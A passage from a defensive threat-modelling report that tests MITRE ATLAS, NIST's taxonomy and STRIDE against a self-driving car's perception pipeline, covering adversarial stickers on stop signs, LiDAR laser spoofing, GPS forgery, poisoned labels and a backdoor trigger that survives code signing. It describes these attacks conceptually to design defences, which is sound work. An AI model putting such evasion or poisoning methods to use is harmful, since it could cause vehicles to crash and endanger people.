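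ATLAS also covers data labels, under AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002). According to the entry, companies often hire outside labelling services to build private datasets, and an adversary can poison a dataset by changing the labels these services produce. The reference pipeline leaves out the people who label the data, so the entry is a useful reminder to add them.

For the model file, Manipulate AI Model has four sub-techniques. Poison AI Model covers changes to the learned parameters, including those caused by training on poisoned data. Modify AI Model Architecture covers changes to the model's structure, which MITRE says can leave the model unable to predict certain classes. In the reference pipeline, such a change could stop the detector from ever reporting pedestrians. Testing should reveal a fleet-wide failure of that kind much sooner than a backdoor triggered by a yellow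 mark. Embed Malware covers hiding malicious code in a model file, and Modify Prompt Construction Logic applies to language models.

### Reading the maturity grades

The "realized" grade for Evade AI Model applies to the technique as a whole, whatever the target. MITRE's text for the entry mentions malware detectors, network scanners and face-recognition systems deceived by deepfakes. A single real incident involving a malware scanner would justify the grade, so it does not show that criminals have fooled cars.

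Parent entries add to the problem because they can have a higher grade than the sub-technique an analyst has in mind. Manipulate AI Model is graded realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that grade. Poison AI Model, the sub-technique that would make a detector misbehave on the road, is graded demonstrated. Craft Adversarial Data is also graded realized, but its only realized sub-technique is Manual Modification, and the optimization methods that most research papers study are graded demonstrated. A threat model should therefore cite the most specific entry available, since citing the parent can overstate the evidence.

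ATLAS grades Physical Environment Access as "demonstrated", which seems about right for sensing attacks in general. The entry covers stickers, lasers, projectors and everything else at F1, so the grade reflects whichever method has the strongest support. A new laser method that has worked only on a laboratory bench would be graded "feasible" on its own, but it appears as "demonstrated" once an analyst files it under this entry. The grade also does not record distance, speed, weather or the sensor model. The phrase "realistic AI-enabled system" leaves open whether the detector must be running in a moving vehicle, and whether the vehicle must do something wrong.

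The grades are still a clear improvement on catalogues that mix theory and observation without labelling them, and they help a team find incidents or exercises. They are best used to find evidence, which the team then checks against the vehicle in question.

### Where the wording no longer fits a vehicle

For the reference pipeline, an attack that fools the detector fits the Impact tactic better than Defense Evasion. MITRE names Evade AI Model as one means of achieving Impact. It defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software" and gives a malware detector as its example. A road-object detector isn't security software, and an attacker who uses a sticker is usually trying to hide a stop sign, not themselves. Defense Evasion would fit better if the attacker wore a patterned shirt to get past a security robot.

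In ATT&CK v19, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, while the July 2026 ATLAS file still uses Defense Evasion. This makes little difference to a perception team, but it could confuse a security operations team that expects the two catalogues to match.

MITRE describes the Impact tactic as disrupting availability or compromising integrity by manipulating "business and operational processes". A generous reading of that phrase includes driving, but the definition gives an analyst no way to distinguish a delivery van that brakes for no reason from a fraud model that approves a bad payment. ATT&CK's industrial matrix at least has Loss of Safety and Manipulation of Control for physical outcomes like the van's.

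External Harms is the ATLAS technique that comes closest to describing a crash. Its five sub-techniques are financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of intellectual property, and none mentions physical injury. User harm includes "a variety of harm types" to individual victims, so it can cover a hurt passenger, but a hurt pedestrian is not a user. Societal harm, whose example is children seeing vulgar content, is an odd label for a collision. MITRE also describes the adversary as abusing access to the victim's system, which is true of a roadside attacker only under the broad definition of access in AI Model Access. I think it is better for an analyst to describe the harm in plain words, such as "unneeded hard braking with following traffic", and add the ATLAS identifier for reference.

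ATLAS covers sensors in about as little detail as outcomes. No technique separates cameras from LiDAR or radar. Physical Countermeasures, an entry about acquiring equipment, does separate tools that mislead the model, such as printed patterns, from tools that disturb the sensor, such as laser pointers and light bulbs. This distinction matters for defence, but the entry for using the equipment does not make it. MITRE also lists Physical Countermeasures only under the Enterprise platform, so filtering the file for Predictive AI removes the one technique that mentions lasers.

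ATLAS covers timing only indirectly. Denial of AI Service describes a flood of requests, but a vehicle's cameras produce frames at a steady rate whatever an outsider does. The technique also covers inputs that demand a lot of useless computation, which could include a road scene built to slow the detector down. The sub-technique Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001, feasible) even mentions inputs to vision models that maximise decision latency, but MITRE files it under Cost Harvesting, where the aim is to run up the victim's computing bill. In the reference pipeline, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would add almost nothing to the computing bill but could make the vehicle brake too late. A light that blinds the camera isn't a clear match either, since the detector continues to run at full speed on useless images.

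Erode AI Model Integrity needs a similar adjustment. It applies to an attacker who provokes false braking on the same street for weeks until the operator withdraws its vehicles, but not to a single false detection that causes a crash, although both affect integrity in the ordinary security sense.

ATLAS has no techniques for tracking or planning, so a false car that the tracker discards after one frame and one that survives long enough to affect the route both fall under Evade AI Model. Because the entries don't specify what comes after "the model", they have the advantage of applying equally well to an end-to-end design in which F4, F5 and F6 no longer exist.

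### Defences in ATLAS and D3FEND

ATLAS addresses physical sensing more fully in its mitigations than in its techniques. Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion (AML.M0009) recommends independent sensors, ideally of different kinds, so that manipulating one does not determine the result. MITRE names visible-light and infrared cameras, depth sensors, radar, LiDAR and microphones. ATLAS includes fusion only as a defence, so it does not prompt a team that relies on fusion to consider what happens if an attacker deceives two sensors at once or exploits the rule that combines them.

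Other mitigations are designed for services on the internet. Under AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017), MITRE suggests serving models from the cloud to reduce adversaries' access to them. A detector that has to produce results many times a second, including in tunnels, can't depend on a network connection. Limits on the number of queries (AML.M0004) don't affect an attacker who puts an adversarial sticker on an object, and MITRE concedes that they may not help against attacks on an offline copy of the model.

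The ATLAS mitigation Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015) involves detecting and blocking adversarial inputs, both digital and physical. A web service can block an input simply by returning an error. If a vehicle rejects a camera frame, however, the planner still has to decide what to do next, and a false alarm on a motorway could itself be dangerous. The mitigation is useful only with a planned fallback, such as slowing down and relying on radar, which the designer has to provide because the entry does not specify one.

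AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) is a mitigation that involves recording a model's inputs and outputs. The reference pipeline is weak here because its event log on F12 holds only what the vehicle tracked. An investigator could see that the vehicle tracked no stop sign, but without the images could not tell whether the cause was a sticker on the sign, a dirty lens or an ordinary detector error.

The most useful addition for perception may be AI Red Team (AML.M0035), which MITRE added in July 2026. MITRE advises testers to consider physical as well as digital attack paths, and to measure effects on the AI task separately from effects on the overall system. None of the techniques makes this distinction between a wrong detection and a system-level effect. A team could record how often the detector misses a stop sign and, separately, how often the vehicle fails to stop.

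D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, adds nothing here so far. It links attacks to defences through the artifacts an attack touches, such as files or network traffic. In August 2026, its page for AML.T0041, MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, listed no artifacts and therefore no inferred defences, and included a request for contributions. MITRE's *AI Model Access*, the D3FEND page for the tactic of that name, repeats the ATLAS definition and also lists no defences.

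The page is probably blank because D3FEND works with digital artifacts, and a road sign is hard to describe as one. ATLAS itself recommends several defences, so the blank page doesn't mean that none exist. But a company that uses software to build its defence plan from D3FEND would get an empty row for F1, which someone would have to notice and fill in.

### Where the growth has gone

ATLAS has 65 techniques and sub-techniques created on or after 30 September 2025, including 14 created that day. Their platform labels show what MITRE has been working on.

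| Platform label | New entries |
|---|---|
| Agentic AI only | 26 |
| Enterprise only | 17 |
| Generative and Agentic AI | 10 |
| Predictive, Generative and Agentic AI | 10 |
| Predictive AI only | 1 |
| Predictive AI and Enterprise | 1 |

None of the new entries concerns physical sensing. The only one labelled for predictive AI alone is Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001), which covers stolen login cookies. Its text discusses chat histories and agent control panels, so the label may be a mistake. The entry labelled for both predictive AI and Enterprise is Generate Deepfakes. Similarly, eight of the 11 new mitigations are about AI agents.

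Cunningham and Dotter explain the emphasis on agentic systems by noting that these systems make decisions and act across different environments with less human oversight, which gives adversaries new opportunities. They also say that Secure AI's member organisations can see emerging risks early because they are close to the adoption of AI. These members plausibly influence what gets written. The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank include five banks, several security companies, Microsoft and Verizon. None is a vehicle maker, and Siemens is probably the closest to sensors and machinery. For the September 2025 additions, MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents.

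The grades partly support MITRE's priorities. Eight of the 26 new agentic-only entries are already graded "realized", meaning that someone has used them in a real incident. Physical Environment Access dates from May 2021 and is still graded only "demonstrated". With limited staff time, MITRE has good reason to document what attackers are doing now, and most organisations that use ATLAS have chatbots and coding agents but no vehicles.

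However, this kind of evidence depends partly on who is looking for it. Companies that run AI agents keep logs and have security staff to read them. A car that brakes for no visible reason leads to a complaint or an insurance claim, which may never reach anyone who would consider an attack as the cause. The difference in grades could therefore reflect how attackers behave, better reporting of agent incidents, or both.

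Some of the growth in ATLAS does help a perception team. The ten entries that apply to all three kinds of AI include Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with sub-techniques for datasets and models, which matters to any carmaker that starts from a public model or dataset. The agentic entries apply to the engineers' own tools around the training service. They might also apply to the vehicle if a manufacturer adds a language model that reads signs and influences the route, because text on a sign could then carry instructions to the model. MITRE is also still updating the older material, and revised all six mitigations with "Predictive AI" in their names on 31 July 2026.

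### When NIST's taxonomy is the better tool

NIST's taxonomy, the source of the definitions of evasion and poisoning used here, organises attacks differently from ATLAS. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The notice refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems, so a search for "AI" may miss the document. Like ATLAS, the draft now focuses on agentic systems, so neither is moving towards sensing.

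Still, NIST's way of sorting attacks does not depend on the application. Two attackers might aim the same laser at the LiDAR when only one of them has a copy of the model file. In ATLAS, their attacks have most of the same entries, with Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) added for the attacker who has the file. In NIST's terms, the attackers differ in knowledge but share a goal and a capability, since both can change the run-time input and neither can change the training data. The backdoor attack with the yellow mark is easy to distinguish from these because it requires changing both.

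This makes the taxonomy more useful when a team is designing a test or comparing published experiments. A test's designers must decide what the simulated attacker may know and access, which a list of ATLAS techniques only implies. Two papers may both report high success rates for "Evade AI Model", even though one assumed full access to the detector and the other assumed none. Averaging or ranking their results without that information would be misleading.

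ATLAS is better than NIST's dimensions for questions such as what an attacker had to do before reaching the detector and whether anyone has done it outside a laboratory. NIST's dimensions do not include evidence of real use. They also omit physical conditions, so an analyst who uses them for a sensor attack still has to add the range, the light, the vehicle's speed and the sensor involved.

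## Applying STRIDE at the interfaces of a sensing pipeline

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy describe known kinds of attack, whereas STRIDE starts from the system diagram. The two standard procedures are STRIDE per element, in which the analyst goes through the parts of the diagram one by one, and STRIDE per interaction, in which they go through the exchanges between parts. Teams have applied STRIDE to real vehicle designs. It works well for a model file that travels over a network, but much less well for a road sign with stickers on it.

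### STRIDE per element

Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) reports that the company's trainers used to ask engineers to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that this worked much better with some structure. They added a chart showing which threat types apply to each kind of part. The analyst looks up the threat types for each part and asks how someone could carry out each one. They write down a concrete threat or a reason to dismiss that threat type, choose defences, and repeat the process until they can accept the remaining threats.

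The chart gives the reference pipeline 88 prompts.

| Kind of part | Threat types to consider | Parts in the pipeline | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 6 |
| Process | All six | 6 | 36 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 12 | 36 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 9 |
| Event log, in addition | Repudiation | 1 | 1 |
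| Total | | | 88 |

Hernan and colleagues' chart has no extra row for logs. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007) explains that the row was added because logs are almost always the defence against repudiation, so an attacker who wants to deny something has a reason to attack the log. In the reference pipeline, someone who could overwrite the event log after a crash could remove the record of what the vehicle tracked.

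The 88 prompts are only questions, and some lead to nothing important. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* says that a team may not care about a given threat to a data flow, but that the flow is still exposed to it. Long lists are a common complaint. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, Microsoft's threat modelling tool proposed 96 threats for a small web service that recognises pictures of huskies. According to the same post, engineers often find the tool's output noisy and slow to review, but it also turns up issues that people forget.

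A prompt such as "tampering with F10" is too general to act on. Hernan and colleagues recommend threat trees, which break a general threat into specific ways of carrying it out and so give the analyst leading questions. One of their questions about tampering is whether a data flow has protection against replay, where an attacker resends a valid old message. On F10, an attacker could send the vehicle an old model that the maker signed but later withdrew because of a known weakness. A signature alone does not stop this, so the vehicle also needs to check a version number.

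Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the method as usable by non-experts. Researchers have separately measured how accurately people use it.

### STRIDE per interaction

Drata's *STRIDE threat model* describes the alternative as focusing on threats that arise from interactions between components. The analyst records each interaction as a sender, a receiver and what passes between them, then considers both ends together to identify which of the six threat types could occur.

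F2 shows why STRIDE per interaction can help. In the per-element chart, spoofing applies to external entities and processes but not to data flows. An analyst who considers F2 alone must therefore record forged satellite signals as tampering, although engineers call this attack "GPS spoofing". The spoofing prompt belongs to the satellites, as an external entity, and may come up an hour later in the meeting. With STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers "satellites send position and time to fusion" as one item and immediately asks whether someone else could be the sender. The analyst also asks whether a malformed signal could crash the fusion software or give the sender control of it.

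The reference pipeline has 12 interactions, one for each flow. The analyst has fewer items to examine than the 24 parts in the per-element method, but each item takes longer. Hernan and colleagues don't mind finding the same threat twice, so duplication isn't a strong reason to prefer one method over the other.

A team short of time may examine only the data flows that cross a trust boundary. UC Davis tells its developers to identify threat types at each boundary in a draft guideline. In the reference pipeline, the flows that cross a boundary are F1, F2, F7, F8 and F10. Each has three prompts, which reduces the total from 88 to 15.

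### The five flows that cross a boundary

| Flow | Threat type | Example | Property violated | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, road scene to sensor driver | Tampering | A roadside laser adds a false car to the LiDAR's returns | Integrity | Compare with a different kind of sensor |
| F1 | Information disclosure | None that matters, since anyone can see the street | Confidentiality | None |
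| F1 | Denial of service | A bright light blinds the camera | Availability | Detect overexposed images, then slow down |
| F2, satellites to fusion | Tampering | Forged signals shift the vehicle's position by a lane | Integrity | Compare with wheel and inertial sensors |
| F2 | Information disclosure | None that matters, since the signals are public | Confidentiality | None |
| F2 | Denial of service | A jammer drowns out the signals | Availability | Detect the loss and estimate position from other sensors |
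| F7, controller to actuators | Tampering | An intruder on the internal network changes a brake command | Integrity | Authentication code and counter on each message |
| F7 | Information disclosure | An intruder reads the commands to learn which false objects cause braking | Confidentiality | Restrict access to the network |
| F7 | Denial of service | A flood of messages delays a brake command | Availability | Priority for safety messages, safe default if they stop |
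| F8, sensor driver to training dataset | Tampering | An intruder alters recordings during upload | Integrity | Signature made on the vehicle |
| F8 | Information disclosure | An eavesdropper obtains faces and number plates | Confidentiality | Encryption |
| F8 | Denial of service | Junk uploads crowd out useful recordings | Availability | Limits per vehicle, storage on board until upload succeeds |
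| F10, training service to model file | Tampering | An intruder swaps the model during the update | Integrity | Maker's signature and a version number |
| F10 | Information disclosure | A thief copies the model and designs attacks on it at home | Confidentiality | Encryption |
| F10 | Denial of service | Blocked updates keep a faulty model in use | Availability | Alert when the version is out of date |

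The same threat type needs different defences at different boundaries. F10 is the easiest to protect, because the maker controls both ends and the vehicle can refuse any file the maker has not signed. F7 also connects two parts the maker chose, so the controller and the brake unit can share a secret key, but the brake unit has very little time to check each message.

On F8, the vehicle can sign its recordings. The signature proves which vehicle made a recording, but not whether someone had altered the street beforehand. The maker does not control the satellites on F2, but the operator of their signal can add authentication to it. An attacker might still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

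None of this is possible for ordinary light on F1, because a road sign cannot hold a key. LiDAR is a partial exception because the sensor sends out its own pulses, so it can vary their pattern and reject returns that don't match. This makes the false car harder to produce, but it doesn't help against a sign with stickers on it, because the sign reflects the pulses like any other object.

### Is an altered sign spoofing, tampering or neither?

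If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the detector reads it as a speed limit of 80, the error occurs in the detector, because the camera captures the sign accurately and F3 delivers the image intact. Analysts disagree about which STRIDE category this attack belongs to.

This attack could count as spoofing because a stop sign passes for something else. Microsoft's chart defines spoofing as impersonating "something or someone else", which doesn't require a person or a computer account. Embrace The Red had trouble classifying this kind of attack and chose spoofing because the adversary is trying to trick the algorithm. But nobody has taken over an identity. The sign is still the road authority's own, standing where the authority put it, and a human driver would probably still stop.

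It is at least as natural to classify the altered sign as tampering. The chart defines tampering as modifying data or code, and a sign stores a message for drivers, which someone has changed without permission. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* classifies adversarial examples as tampering. So does the appendix of the Embrace The Red post, although this contradicts the post's main text. However, STRIDE's examples of tampering involve a program file on a disk and a packet on a network. The image of the altered sign is an accurate record, and no data inside the vehicle have changed.

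One could also reasonably say that the attack is neither, because the failure occurred in the detector's interpretation and STRIDE has no threat type for a component that makes a mistake on genuine input. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for machine learning, describes almost the same case, in which a coloured light shone on a stop sign keeps a self-driving car from recognising it. It likens the attack to elevation of privilege and remote code execution. The attack does give someone outside the car some unauthorised control over its speed, although the comparison sounds exaggerated because the attacker runs no code.

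The choice of label matters mainly when a team uses it to choose a defence. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology", but they also suggest matching each threat type to the technologies that usually counter it.

| Label | Defence it suggests | Effect on the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Establish that the sign is genuine, for example from a map of known signs | Works where the map is current, fails at new or temporary signs |
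| Tampering, applied to the data | Sign or encrypt the camera's images on F3 | None |
| Tampering, applied to the sign | Inspect signs, use surfaces that stickers don't hold to | Helps, but depends on the road authority |
| Elevation of privilege | Limit what one sign reading can make the planner do | Prevents a dangerous speed-up, though the detector is still wrong |
| None of the six | Train and test the detector on altered signs | Reduces errors on alterations like those in training |

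Like ATT&CK's Manipulation of View, the second row misleads a team into protecting data that nobody has tampered with. The elevation-of-privilege label looks odd but leads to a useful design rule. The planner could slow down based on a single camera reading but require a second source before speeding up.

Hernan and colleagues recommend asking whether a technology can mitigate the threat and whether anyone would really use it in the scenario. Signing F3 would not mitigate the threat. It therefore seems best to describe the event in a sentence, add whichever label the team prefers, and test each proposed defence against that sentence.

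### A poisoned model with a valid signature

The yellow-mark backdoor raises a similar problem. Suppose an intruder on the maker's servers changes the labels on F9, and the maker signs the poisoned model without noticing. The vehicle then verifies the signature on F10 and installs the model.

Most analysts would rightly call this tampering, since someone modified data without permission, but the category can still mislead a team about where to act. An analyst who records "tampering with the model" at F10 will find a signature already in place and mark the threat as solved. If the analyst records it at F9 instead, they will look for controls on the labels, such as having a second person check a sample or having the labeller sign each batch.

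*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) works through a similar case at a solar-energy company. Small logging devices at the power stations sign their measurements before the company uses them to train a model that predicts equipment failures. These signatures let the analyst rule out false measurements injected along the way. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't stop an attacker from flipping them. The reference pipeline has the same gap between F8, where the vehicle can sign its recordings, and F9.

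Sophos classifies a model with a hidden backdoor as spoofing, and there is an argument for this too, because the engineers mistake the poisoned model for the one they meant to build. A team that follows this label will check where the file came from, and the check will succeed because the file did come from the maker. To find the backdoor, the team would have to test the model on signs with the yellow mark, which it has no reason to try.

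Marshall and colleagues compare a backdoored model to a compromised update mechanism or certificate authority, the body whose signature others rely on, instead of using STRIDE's categories here. This comparison is the most helpful of the set. When a trusted signer has signed something bad, the usual response is to revoke the signature and return to an earlier version. A vehicle maker should therefore plan a fleet-wide rollback in advance and have someone outside the training team approve each release.

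Their specific advice is less helpful to this maker. They assume a malicious outside company did the training, and recommend training sensitive models in-house, which the maker already does. For poisoned data, they suggest watching for daily shifts in the dataset and rejecting examples that make the model perform worse. Both checks would probably miss the poisoning, because a few hundred marked signs among millions of images would barely shift the dataset, and a good backdoor doesn't change how the model performs on ordinary images.

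Repudiation is easy to forget here. Embrace The Red asks how anyone could prove that a particular person updated a production model. The vehicle's event log would not help against an insider who denies changing the labels, so the maker would need a second log on its own servers.

### Why F3 to F5 look safe

F3, F4 and F5 connect processes on the same vehicle, and none of them crosses a trust boundary. A team that checks only boundary crossings therefore does not examine them.

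The false car from the laser attack passes through all three as valid data. The object list on F4, for example, comes from the right process, on time and in the correct format, so authentication and format checks succeed.

Going through all 88 prompts does not solve this. The prompts for F4 concern someone altering, reading or blocking the object list, and none leads the analyst to consider a list that is wrong even though nobody has tampered with it. The analyst might find the attack at F1, but then has to trace it through the vehicle without any prompt to do so.

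Hernan and colleagues write that a strict theorist would ignore flows inside a boundary, because everything there is trusted by definition, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathise with both and suggest spending more effort on exposed flows. They examine flows inside the boundary because the analyst may have drawn it in the wrong place, for example by assuming that a database is on the same machine. In the reference vehicle, the planner can receive a false car even when the boundary is in the right place.

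They also give a warning that applies better here, that components which each resist spoofing may not resist it when combined, often because the combination breaks an assumption that one component relied on. The planner assumes that every object on F5 exists. Nobody guarantees this, since the detector's designers promised only a certain accuracy on test images.

They also tell analysts not to get too caught up in tracing the consequences of each threat. This saves time with the sales database in their example, but with a vehicle the analysis would stop before determining whether the planner brakes.

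Engineers have better reasons to trust internal data in ordinary software than in a machine-learning pipeline. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that threat modelling developed around deterministic software, with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs, and that AI systems break many of these assumptions. A payroll program given valid input should produce correct output unless it has a bug, but a detector can misidentify the sign in a valid image without any bug that a programmer could fix.

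### Repairs, tested on the altered sign

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps STRIDE's six threat types but redefines the security properties behind them for machine learning. The analyst lists the assets in a model's life cycle, such as raw data, labels and the trained model, works out how each could fail to perform its function, and matches each failure to a property and its threat type. The 2021 paper covers data assets, and the 2022 paper adds models and other artefacts.

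Starting from failure is an improvement for perception, because an asset can fail without an intruder. The method's questions also cover consequences at the next level up and for the whole system, so an analyst would trace how a wrong object list leads to an unnecessary stop.

The redefined properties fit the altered sign less well. Mauri and Damiani define authenticity to mean that a model verifiably generated its own output. The detector did generate the wrong reading, so authenticity holds. They define authorization to mean that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model, a condition no vehicle on a public road can meet. Their definition of integrity fits best, if the sign counts as information the model uses and the stickers as an unauthorised change to it. Yet their table places attacks that stealthily alter a deployed model's input under raw data, for which it lists spoofing,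 disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege as possible threats, but not tampering. The 2022 paper also lists evasion under deployed models, where all six threats are possible, so the analyst still has to choose among them.

STRIDE-AI also describes a model's outputs as failing when they have high entropy, meaning that the model spreads probability over many answers and so gives little information. This description would miss the mistake of a detector that assigns 97% probability to the wrong speed limit, because that output has low entropy. The method handles the poisoned labels better, as the solar-energy case shows. That case is the method's only worked example in the two papers, and it involves no cameras or moving machines.

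Marshall and colleagues' guidance is useful in a different way, because teams that follow it assume that their training data and data supplier are compromised. On the reference diagram, an analyst would therefore draw a new trust boundary across F9, which raises the number of boundary prompts from 15 to 18 and makes the threat of poisoned labels obvious. Marshall and colleagues also ask how a team would notice wrong outputs that caused no error reports, which is the right question for F4.

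Their severity ratings conflict for the altered sign. They rate an attack that makes a model return any wrong answer as "important", comparing it to a temporary denial of service, and an adversarial example in the physical world as "critical", comparing it to elevation of privilege. Stickers that make the detector report anything other than a stop sign fit both descriptions. The difference may not matter for the planner, which in either case receives no indication that it should stop.

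Feature squeezing, one of the suggested defences, could run on a vehicle. The system simplifies an image, for example by reducing its range of colours, and runs the model on both the original and the simplified copy. If the two answers differ a lot, someone may have manipulated the input. Simplifying an image is more likely to remove fine patterns than large black and white stickers, so this check may not catch the altered sign. It also takes extra computing time in every cycle.

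A simpler repair is to draw the scene as an untrusted party. Hernan and colleagues do this with the salespeople's laptops in their example. They first draw the programs on each laptop in detail, then replace them all with an external entity, because an attacker who controls a laptop can send anything. The reference pipeline already shows the road scene as an external entity. An analyst could also add a separate entity, "person at the roadside", and treat everything derived from F1, including the object list on F4, as that person's input.

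This lets the analyst find the altered sign without arguing about labels, by asking only what the person at the roadside could make the vehicle do. It also brings F3 to F5 back into the search. But it helps little with defences, because a vehicle cannot simply refuse input from the street. And if all the planner's input comes from an untrusted source, the marking no longer helps prioritise threats.

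The last repair adds conditions to the interfaces. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, suggest asking whether a team validates a deployed model's inputs and applies any additional validation to its outputs. They don't give conditions for vehicles, but some are easy to propose. The detector could attach a confidence value to each object on F4 and list which sensors support it. Fusion could pass an object to F5 only if it has appeared in several frames and moves in a physically possible way.

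These conditions are promising against the false car, because a laser that fools the LiDAR does not put a car in the camera image, and a false object may jump about in ways that a real car can't. They perform worse on the altered sign. The detector's confidence may be high, and the stickers appear in every frame, so the false reading persists as steadily as a true one would. The LiDAR can confirm that a board is there, but generally not what is printed on it. A plausibility rule has a better chance of catching the false reading, because a limit of 80 makes little sense just before a junction. A map would help more, but the reference pipeline does not include one.

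A sticker that makes the detector miss the sign is harder still to handle, because conditions on F4 and F5 apply to objects in the list, and a missed sign isn't in the list. The vehicle would need an independent reason to expect a stop sign at that spot, such as a map entry, the layout of the junction or a detection from another vehicle. Each of these adds a new data flow, with three STRIDE prompts of its own.

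## Published threat models of vehicles and other sensing systems

Several research teams have published STRIDE threat models of self-driving cars. Each is best read as a case report of how one team applied the method to one design. *Autonomous Driving Security* (Hoque and Hasan) models a car built from separate modules, much like the reference pipeline. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sheik, Maple and colleagues, 2023) adds the servers such a car depends on. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and then models a generic car's electronics and networks. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses Threat Dragon, a free diagramming tool from the software-security non-profit OWASP.

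| Threat model | What the diagram shows | Threats | Scoring | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and Hasan | Modules from sensors to control | 19 under STRIDE, 2 outside it | None | Entry point and target |
| Sheik and colleagues | 31 groups of components in the vehicle, nearby servers and the cloud | 132 from research, checked against 63 real attacks | DREAD, average from 0 to 5 | Part of a "data analysis" box |
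| Yousseef and colleagues | Four layers of hardware, networks and applications | Attacks on each asset, split by STRIDE type | DREAD, sum from 5 to 15 | Not listed as an asset |
| Wong Paz and colleagues | 8 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores | 42 | DREAD, average of ratings from 1 to 4 | Target |

The totals are not comparable, because the teams count differently. Yousseef and colleagues rate one attack on the car's mobile connection separately under all six threat types, while Hoque and Hasan put all adversarial examples into one entry. All four models cover generic road vehicles, so they are weak evidence about drones or warehouse robots.

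### What each team drew

A team's system diagram largely determined whether it looked at perception. Yousseef and colleagues drew control units, internal networks, radio links and an applications layer. Elsewhere in the survey they discuss altered stop signs and a demonstrated attack on Tesla's Autopilot, but their threat table includes neither. The table covers the assets in the diagram, which don't include the detector.

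Sheik and colleagues put object recognition in the same analysis box as sensor fusion, decision-making and vehicle control. This box combines four of the six processes in the reference pipeline, so the diagram does not show F4, F5 or F6. F3 is also missing, because the appendix to *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* shows no data flow between the sensors and the analysis box. Sensor data go into storage, and the analysis box works on the stored data. An analyst using this diagram would think about someone altering stored images, but would have no reason to ask about an image on its way from the camera to the detector.

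Wong Paz and colleagues drew perception, fusion, path planning and decision-making as separate processes, so an analyst can ask about the flows between them. They also drew remote, physical and insider attackers as separate external entities. This resembles the "person at the roadside" repair and gives the analyst an obvious place to start.

The team treated the weather in the same way, with less success. It modelled rain, fog and snow as external actors and classed the resulting threats as tampering, even though it says that they aren't malicious. It also mentions that an attacker could use a fog machine. But the recommended defence against "spoofing snow" is a heated sensor, which any carmaker in a cold country would consider without a threat model. Mixing hazards with attacks also makes the list of 42 look more thorough on security than it is.

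### Attacks on the learned model

Hoque and Hasan give the learned model the most attention. They list it as an entry point for attackers and describe three kinds of threat to it: adversarial examples, theft of its architecture and weights, and a Trojan attack. The Trojan attack is a backdoor like the yellow-mark one, but the attacker adds it by retraining a finished model. In their example, a car makes a U-turn in the middle of the road when it detects a particular sign.

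As a defence, they suggest studying the distribution of the model's wrong answers, since a Trojan pushes many of them towards the same output. On the reference vehicle, an engineer might notice that misread stop signs are nearly always classified as speed limits. But this works only if the mistakes studied include signs with the trigger.

Wong Paz and colleagues also list a poisoned decision-making model and recommend securing the training pipeline. But their threat model includes no training service or training dataset, so they cannot use it to work out what in the pipeline needs securing, such as who labels the data or who could alter a recording during upload. None of the four teams examines F8 and F9 in detail.

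In the appendix to Sheik and colleagues' paper, the entry closest to an attack on a learned model is "white-box and black-box attack". The paper lists it under the vehicle's monitoring module, which has a black-box recorder as its example, rather than under the component that contains object recognition. Someone who wanted to protect the detector would probably not look under the monitoring module.

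None of the four teams uses ATLAS, although all four published after its release. Several of their entries match ATLAS techniques. The Trojan attack corresponds to Poison AI Model, and the poisoned decision model to Training Data Poisoning. The ATLAS maturity grades would also have indicated the strength of the evidence, which neither paper labels. ATLAS might also have widened the search for threats. Hoque and Hasan assume an attacker who already knows the model's weights and architecture, whereas the ATLAS entry for substitute models covers an attacker who doesn't.

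ATT&CK plays a smaller part in these models than their wording suggests. Sheik and colleagues use its terms "tactic" and "technique" to describe adversaries, but their threat tables use STRIDE categories. Yousseef and colleagues compare ATT&CK with STRIDE and DREAD but do not apply ATT&CK to their architecture. They recommend it for modelling camera and sensor spoofing, but it fits poorly because the industrial matrix has no technique for F1. They also say that matrix has about 300 tactics, when it has 12. ATT&CK would have suited their account of the 2015 Jeep Cherokee hack much better, because the researchers who carried out the hack moved step by step from the mobile network through the entertainment system to the brakes.

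### Which flows each team examined

The table places each team's threats on the reference pipeline. The match is approximate, since none of the teams used this diagram.

| Flow | Hoque and Hasan | Sheik and colleagues | Yousseef and colleagues | Wong Paz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, road scene | False signals, blinding, altered signs | Attacks on cameras, LiDAR and ultrasonic sensors | Physical damage to sensors | False objects, blinding, altered signs, weather |
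| F2, satellites | Forged signals | Forged and jammed signals | Forged signals | Forged signals |
| F3, sensor data | Intercepted camera feed | Only through storage | Messages on the internal network | Faked sensor identity, altered or stolen data |
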